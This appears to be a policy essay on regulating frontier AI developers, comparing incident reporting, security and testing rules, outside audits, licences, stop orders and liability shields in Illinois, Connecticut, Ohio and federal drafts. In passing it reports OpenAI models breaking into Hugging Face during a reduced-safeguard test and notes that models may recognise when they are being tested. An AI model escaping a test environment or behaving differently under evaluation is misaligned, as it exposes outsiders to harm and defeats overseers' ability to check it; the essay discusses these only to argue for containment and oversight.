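Other developers also need to hear about the weakness. Illinois keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in January 2029, so a competitor with the same weakness might wait a year to learn of it. But confidentiality encourages people to report honestly, and American aviation has relied on it since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of mistakes from pilots. Flying has become much safer since then, but so much else has changed that nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

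### Securing and testing models

Security is the best candidate for a strict rule, because officials can specify and check many of the precautions, and because it has some of the best evidence. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that requiring a second step at login reduced the risk of a break-in by more than 99 per cent. They studied ordinary business accounts, however, and a foreign intelligence service would be much harder to keep out. Enforcing rules by inspection can also work. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) found that randomly assigned safety inspections in California reduced workplace injuries by about 9 per cent, with no detectable loss of jobs.

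The Hugging Face breach suggests one such rule, that developers must isolate a model from the internet when they test it with reduced safeguards. After the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Isolation would make some tests less realistic, but that drawback would fall mostly on the developer, and outsiders would no longer bear the risk of an escape.

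The evidence for required testing is weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important duties in one proposed federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Tests can show that a model can help make a weapon, but they are much worse at showing that it is safe, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions or the model may have recognised the test. In the earlier example, a six-month delay is worthwhile only if testing catches at least 56 per cent of flaws, and nobody knows whether today's tests do.

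Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and review them every year, rather than tie developers to a fixed list of tests. Better tests would help too. The $100 million a year in the June draft would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss by 1 in 100,000.

Federal testing is currently voluntary, so a developer with an alarming model can decline to take part. President Trump signed an executive order on reviews of new frontier models a few days before the June draft appeared, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

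### Outside audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, give it access to unredacted documents and publish a version of its report. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, including its own plan, but does not have to judge whether the plan is good enough. A developer with a poor plan could therefore pass every audit.

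The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft bill has the same problem. According to Tom's Hardware, it would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluators' independence.

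Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors, who often falsely reported that a factory met the limit. In an experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) assigned some factories a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

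Illinois could copy most of this design by assigning auditors itself and charging developers for them. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because experts can disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous, whereas inspectors with the same equipment should get the same reading from a chimney. The experiment is therefore good evidence for auditing things that people can measure, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but the case for auditing whether a model is safe enough still rests on argument.

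### Licences

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until officials approve it. No American law requires this for frontier AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law that, among other things, required the government to approve AI products before release (Steptoe, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*, 2026).

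The FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from building or running a frontier model without a current registration. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day. Registration would differ from a licence because the developer would only have to pay a fee and state facts such as its address and owners, and nobody would have to decide that its models are safe.

Medicine provides the best evidence on licensing, and it supports both sides. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies, nearly all in countries that had allowed it. Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that the new rules cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off overall. An AI licence could do similar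 good and similar damage, but drug reviewers can rely on clinical trials, and AI reviewers have no equivalent. Officials who can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one would delay new models without preventing many disasters.

Legislators have tried to spare start-ups the cost of safety rules by exempting smaller companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would need a safety plan and an annual audit only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. Such an exemption is safe only as long as dangerous models are expensive to build. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Congress should let them do both, so that they can respond if a small company learns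 to build a dangerous model cheaply.

Developers might also move abroad. Suppose the $5 billion safeguard lowers the yearly risk from domestic developers by 0.05 percentage points, but some of them move to a country without the rule and add back 0.02 points. The safeguard would then be worth only $3 billion a year, and the home country would lose jobs. A government can reduce this problem by applying its rules to every model that companies sell in its market, as the EU does. If the US did the same, an American company that moved its headquarters abroad would still have to comply to sell to American customers. Such rules work less well against developers that publish their weights for free, because they may not need customers in any particular country.

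### Orders to stop

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

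Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Letting the department act before a court rules makes more sense when the danger is imminent, because a wrongful 45-day suspension costs a developer money, while even a one-day delay could let a model spread too widely to be recalled. Time limits and court review also make this power harder to abuse.

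The fine may be too small to deter developers. In the earlier example, releasing a model six months early earns its developer $2 billion, or about $11 million a day. The maximum fine for ignoring an order would be $10 million per violation per day, so a developer might profit even after paying it. Deliberate violations would also be crimes, which would probably worry executives more than the fine.

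The European Commission already has a similar power. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. No order like this is yet known to have prevented an AI catastrophe, so the case for the power rests on argument and on experience elsewhere, which suggests that regulators may act too slowly. American regulators let Boeing's 737 MAX keep flying after a crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and grounded it the following March, after a second crash had killed 157 more. Officials may hesitate even longer to stop a profitable model that has not yet hurt anyone. If anyone can download the model, the order would have to come before its release.

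## Can liability replace safety rules, or rules replace liability?

Neither liability nor safety rules can fully replace the other when a catastrophe is possible. Liability does little to prevent a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer, and safety rules cover only the precautions that officials have thought of. American politicians have nevertheless proposed replacing each with the other. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, while an Illinois bill would excuse many developers from paying for catastrophes if they published safety plans.

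### Why might one measure not be enough?

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares the two measures in an economic model with one developer. The developer first decides how novel to make its AI system. A more novel system is more useful, but its effect on outsiders is more uncertain. The developer can then release the system to everyone or test it on a small group first. In the model, even a tiny test reveals exactly how much harm a full release would do.

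The developer charges users everything the system is worth to them. It suffers from the harm as much as any other person does, but ignores what everyone else suffers. Let $U$ be the total benefit of a release, $h$ the harm to each person, and $N$ the number of people besides the developer. The developer releases the system if $h\le U$, but society gains only if

$$(N+1)\times h\le U$$

Requiring tests is therefore not enough, because the developer may release a system that the test has shown to do more harm than good.

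A regulator could refuse to approve a system that would do more harm than good, but the developer would still have a reason to build something too risky. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cautious design would bring $10 billion of benefits and do $1 billion of harm, while an ambitious one would bring $12 billion and do $8 billion of harm. The regulator would approve either, because both do more good than harm. If the developer receives the benefits but doesn't pay for the harm, it builds the ambitious one to earn $2 billion more, although society gains only $4 billion instead of $9 billion. A developer that had to pay for the harm would choose the cautious design.

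Unlimited liability would solve every problem in this model, but Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer that never has to pay more than its revenue. Suppose a system would earn $5 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that would cost outsiders $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million, so it releases the system untested. If the law requires a test and the test finds the flaw, releasing the system would cost the developer all its revenue, so it has no reason to go ahead, even though it could never pay the full $10 trillion.

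The table shows which decisions match society's best choice in the model when a system is uncertain enough to be worth testing.

| Policy | How novel the system is | Whether the developer tests it | Whether it releases the system after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests, no liability | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Required tests and official approval, no liability | Too novel | Right | Right |
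| Liability up to revenue, no required tests | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Required tests and liability up to revenue | Right | Right | Right |

Even the last policy delays systems that are safe enough to release immediately. The delay matters little if a test takes three months and people then use the system for years.

A bigger problem is that real tests miss flaws. If a test catches 90 per cent of them, a system that passes still has about a 0.1 per cent chance of having one. The expected harm is then $10 billion, twice the system's benefit, but the developer releases the system because it expects to pay only $5 million. Tests can also be dangerous, though in the model a test on a few people does almost no harm. A single terrorist in the test group could start a pandemic, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

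*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a rewritten version of the paper, allows for tests that leave some doubt and for developers that are more optimistic than the rest of society, and it reaches a different conclusion. Liability now fails even if the developer could pay in full, because a developer that expects little harm also expects to pay little. A tax on expected harm would have to depend on what each developer believed, and developers could lie about that to pay less. The best policy is for a regulator to limit the number of users at first, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. If a release is irreversible, the regulator has to decide at the start.

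The two versions conflict less than they seem to. In the new one, the developer has already built its system, so the model leaves out the choice of how novel to make it, which developers got wrong under approval alone in the earlier version. The new version also judges every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that worries too much still counts as right. Together, they are a good argument for giving officials a say over risky releases while using liability to influence what developers build.

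### Is existing liability law enough?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators liable for what they build, Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI policy lead, thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland.

Bessent gave his reasons in a television interview, Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. He said the companies have to take responsibility for themselves and can slow down whenever they like. He imagined a company warning of a 10 per cent chance of extinction while asking the government to remove its liability, and called such a shield "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

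A company that expects a disaster should not also be shielded from liability for it. But liability alone may not prevent one, because nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and a company that slowed down alone could lose its customers to rivals.

Existing law might not make developers pay for smaller disasters either, because courts have few precedents and the main hacking law requires proof of intent. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must keep their models from contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Congress could settle both questions by passing one of the pending liability bills. That would be a new law, but it would fit the administration's preference for liability better than leaving victims to test old laws in court.

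The administration has not relied on private lawsuits alone. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Disclosure makes liability more effective because people cannot sue over a breach they never hear about. But the task force did not say what would happen to companies that failed to disclose. Laws that set deadlines and fines, like those in California, New York and Illinois, give companies a clearer reason to comply.

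According to Pringle, Trump has written that a strong and intelligent president is the only guardrail AI needs. A president can act faster than a court, but a developer deciding whether to spend $500 million on a safeguard would have to guess what the current president, or the next one, would do.

### Could a published safety plan replace liability?

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill would shield an AI developer from liability for a critical harm unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. A developer is reckless, roughly, if it knows of a serious danger and ignores it. The bill would therefore protect a developer that was only negligent, meaning that it should have known about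 the danger but didn't.

The protocol would have to summarise how the developer tests its models, secures them and decides when one is too risky. The bill does not specify how safe a model has to be. To keep the shield, a developer would have to follow the protocol only until release, so it could apparently stop watching for misuse a month later. It would not have to publish anything about a new model if it reasonably expected no material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

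Suppose terrorists use a model to plan a chemical attack, and a court finds that the developer was negligent but not reckless. If damages are $10 million per death, the developer would pay $900 million for an attack that killed 90 people but nothing for one that killed 100. The liability shield would therefore remove the threat of damages just as the harm became catastrophic.

The shield would also weaken developers' reasons to buy safeguards. In the earlier trillion-dollar example, a $500 million safeguard reduced expected damages by $300 million for a developer worth $300 billion. Under SB 3444, it would save the developer nothing unless a court would call its absence reckless. The developer might then turn down even a $1 million safeguard.

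Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026) that the bill sets the bar very low, because liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

OpenAI has given different accounts of its position. In April, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in favour of it, arguing that a federal framework would be better than inconsistent state rules. A spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.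 Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the liability shield. She said some people had mistaken the company's silence on that part of the bill for an endorsement, according to an article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it contributed to a more coordinated approach to safety. This explanation is hard to accept, because the bill makes publishing a protocol a condition of the shield, not a duty. Without the shield, a developer would face no consequence under the bill for failing to publish one.

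By then both companies had endorsed SB 315, which requires safety plans and yearly audits. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to committee a week later, and the governor signed SB 315 in July. OpenAI has called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. SB 315 also has what Davis Wright Tremaine describes as a "safe-harbor provision", which lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent standard. This spares them duplicate paperwork but does not protect them from victims' claims.

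Public opinion may have made the shield hard to defend. The Secure AI Project, which campaigns for safety laws, said that 90 per cent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). The question, as the group's policy director described it, did not mention what the companies would have to do in return, so an exemption with stricter conditions could have more support.

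A full shield from liability for those who follow the rules would make sense only if the rules required every precaution worth taking, which they rarely do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No law required radios on tugs, and most owners did not supply them, but the court held the tugs' owner liable. If following the existing rules had protected owners from liability, they would have had less reason to buy radios until the law required them.

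### Should passing an inspection reduce liability?

American courts normally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, but not proof. Even if a developer showed that it ran every required test, a victim could argue that a sensible company would have done more. Some states want to give developers more protection if an outside body has checked their systems.

Fathom, a nonprofit, developed the best-known version of this idea. Under its plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to work out technical standards and check AI systems against them. CSIS compares this with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which gives makers of antiterrorism technology some protection from lawsuits if their products pass government vetting.

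Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which the state may license up to five verifiers from July 2027. Developers and deployers can choose whether to use them. Courts will give a successful check a defined weight as evidence. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

Under Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August, a company that passed a verifier's check would be presumed not liable for the kind of harm the verifier had examined. California's SB 813 proposed a liability safe harbour for systems certified by licensed private bodies.

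| | What the developer does | What a victim has to prove, besides the cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Takes reasonable care | The developer was probably careless |
| Connecticut pilot | Passes a voluntary check | The same, but the check counts as evidence for the developer |
| Ohio HB 628 | Passes a check | Clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misleading the verifier, or hiding a serious risk found later |
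| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishes a protocol and report, and follows the protocol until release | The developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly |

Ohio's presumption could be harder to overcome than the Illinois shield, even though it sounds milder, because recklessness is not on its list of exceptions. A developer that honestly passed its check and then ignored an obvious danger might keep its protection in Ohio but lose it under SB 3444. Ohio would require more in advance, though, because an outsider would have to examine the system.

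The effect on a developer's incentives depends on how much the presumption reduces a victim's chance of winning. When the $300 billion developer had a one-in-two chance of escaping liability, buying the $500 million safeguard reduced its expected liability by $150 million. If the presumption cut victims' chance of winning to one in twenty, the safeguard would reduce expected liability by only $15 million. The developer would then have even less reason to buy it, so the verifier would have to insist on it.

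That trade could still be worthwhile for the largest disasters. Liability was too weak to make this developer buy the safeguard, so society would gain if a verifier required it in return for the presumption. The trade looks worse for a $100 million accident, which the developer could pay for and would otherwise try hard to prevent.

A government can also require the check without offering developers anything in return. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft from June, would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verifier within a year and be checked again every six months. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would also judge whether the developer's safety plan was adequate.

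### Would the verifiers be strict enough?

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds and could choose whichever agency was most generous. CSIS, which summarises his argument, replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, while states would license the verifiers. The Connecticut and Ohio texts also forbid a verifier's staff from working for a company they check or owning shares in it. In Ohio, a company that misled its verifier would lose the presumption.

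Fathom, which promotes the verifiers, paid for the CSIS research, as the paper discloses. This funding is a reason for caution about CSIS's defence but does not disprove it. Part of the reply is wrong, however. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had officially recognised certain rating agencies since 1975, and Congress gave it the power to register and inspect them in 2006. Official status did not stop the agencies from giving top ratings to bonds that later failed.

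The ban on owning shares would not solve the problem Weil describes either. Suppose five verifiers compete for a developer's $10 million-a-year contract. A strict verifier could lose the contract even if everyone followed the rules. Assigning verifiers at random, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, would be a better remedy.

CSIS also argues that insurers would scrutinize verified systems themselves, because they lose money if one causes harm. This is a good argument for ordinary business uses. The insurer AIUC already makes companies pass a safety standard before it covers them, and it requires outside evaluations every quarter. But specialist policies pay at most $50 million, so an insurer would have little at stake in a $100 billion disaster. A presumption against liability would reduce that stake further by making claims harder to win.

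Connecticut's approach is safer while nobody knows how good the verifiers are. If a verifier approves a dangerous system, a victim can still present evidence that the developer was careless, whereas under Ohio's bill the mistaken approval could decide the case in the developer's favor.

### What if federal law removes one measure?

Congress can override state law, and it sometimes removes people's right to sue without replacing it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure. The Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of the device blocked his claims under state law, although federal law gave him no right to damages. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over the warning label on a federally approved drug, because Congress had not written a similar override for drugs.

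The same problem could arise with AI. For three years, the Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. CSIS notes that the boundary between the two is unsettled. Illinois's rules for developers appear close to that boundary, while Connecticut's voluntary pilot looks less likely to be overridden.

The federal draft would replace many of the state safety rules it removed, but its effect on liability is less certain. Courts might decide that a state law like the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, regulates development and is therefore overridden. If they did, and Congress had created no equivalent, victims would have to rely on older laws on negligence and defective products. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence saying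 that the override does not affect claims for damages.

Removing state safety rules without replacing them would also weaken liability. The administration's March framework proposed that Congress override state AI laws. If Congress did so without passing federal rules, developers would no longer have to report incidents to state officials or, in Illinois, submit to outside audits. Victims would have less evidence for the lawsuits the administration wants to rely on. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until a federal one takes effect.
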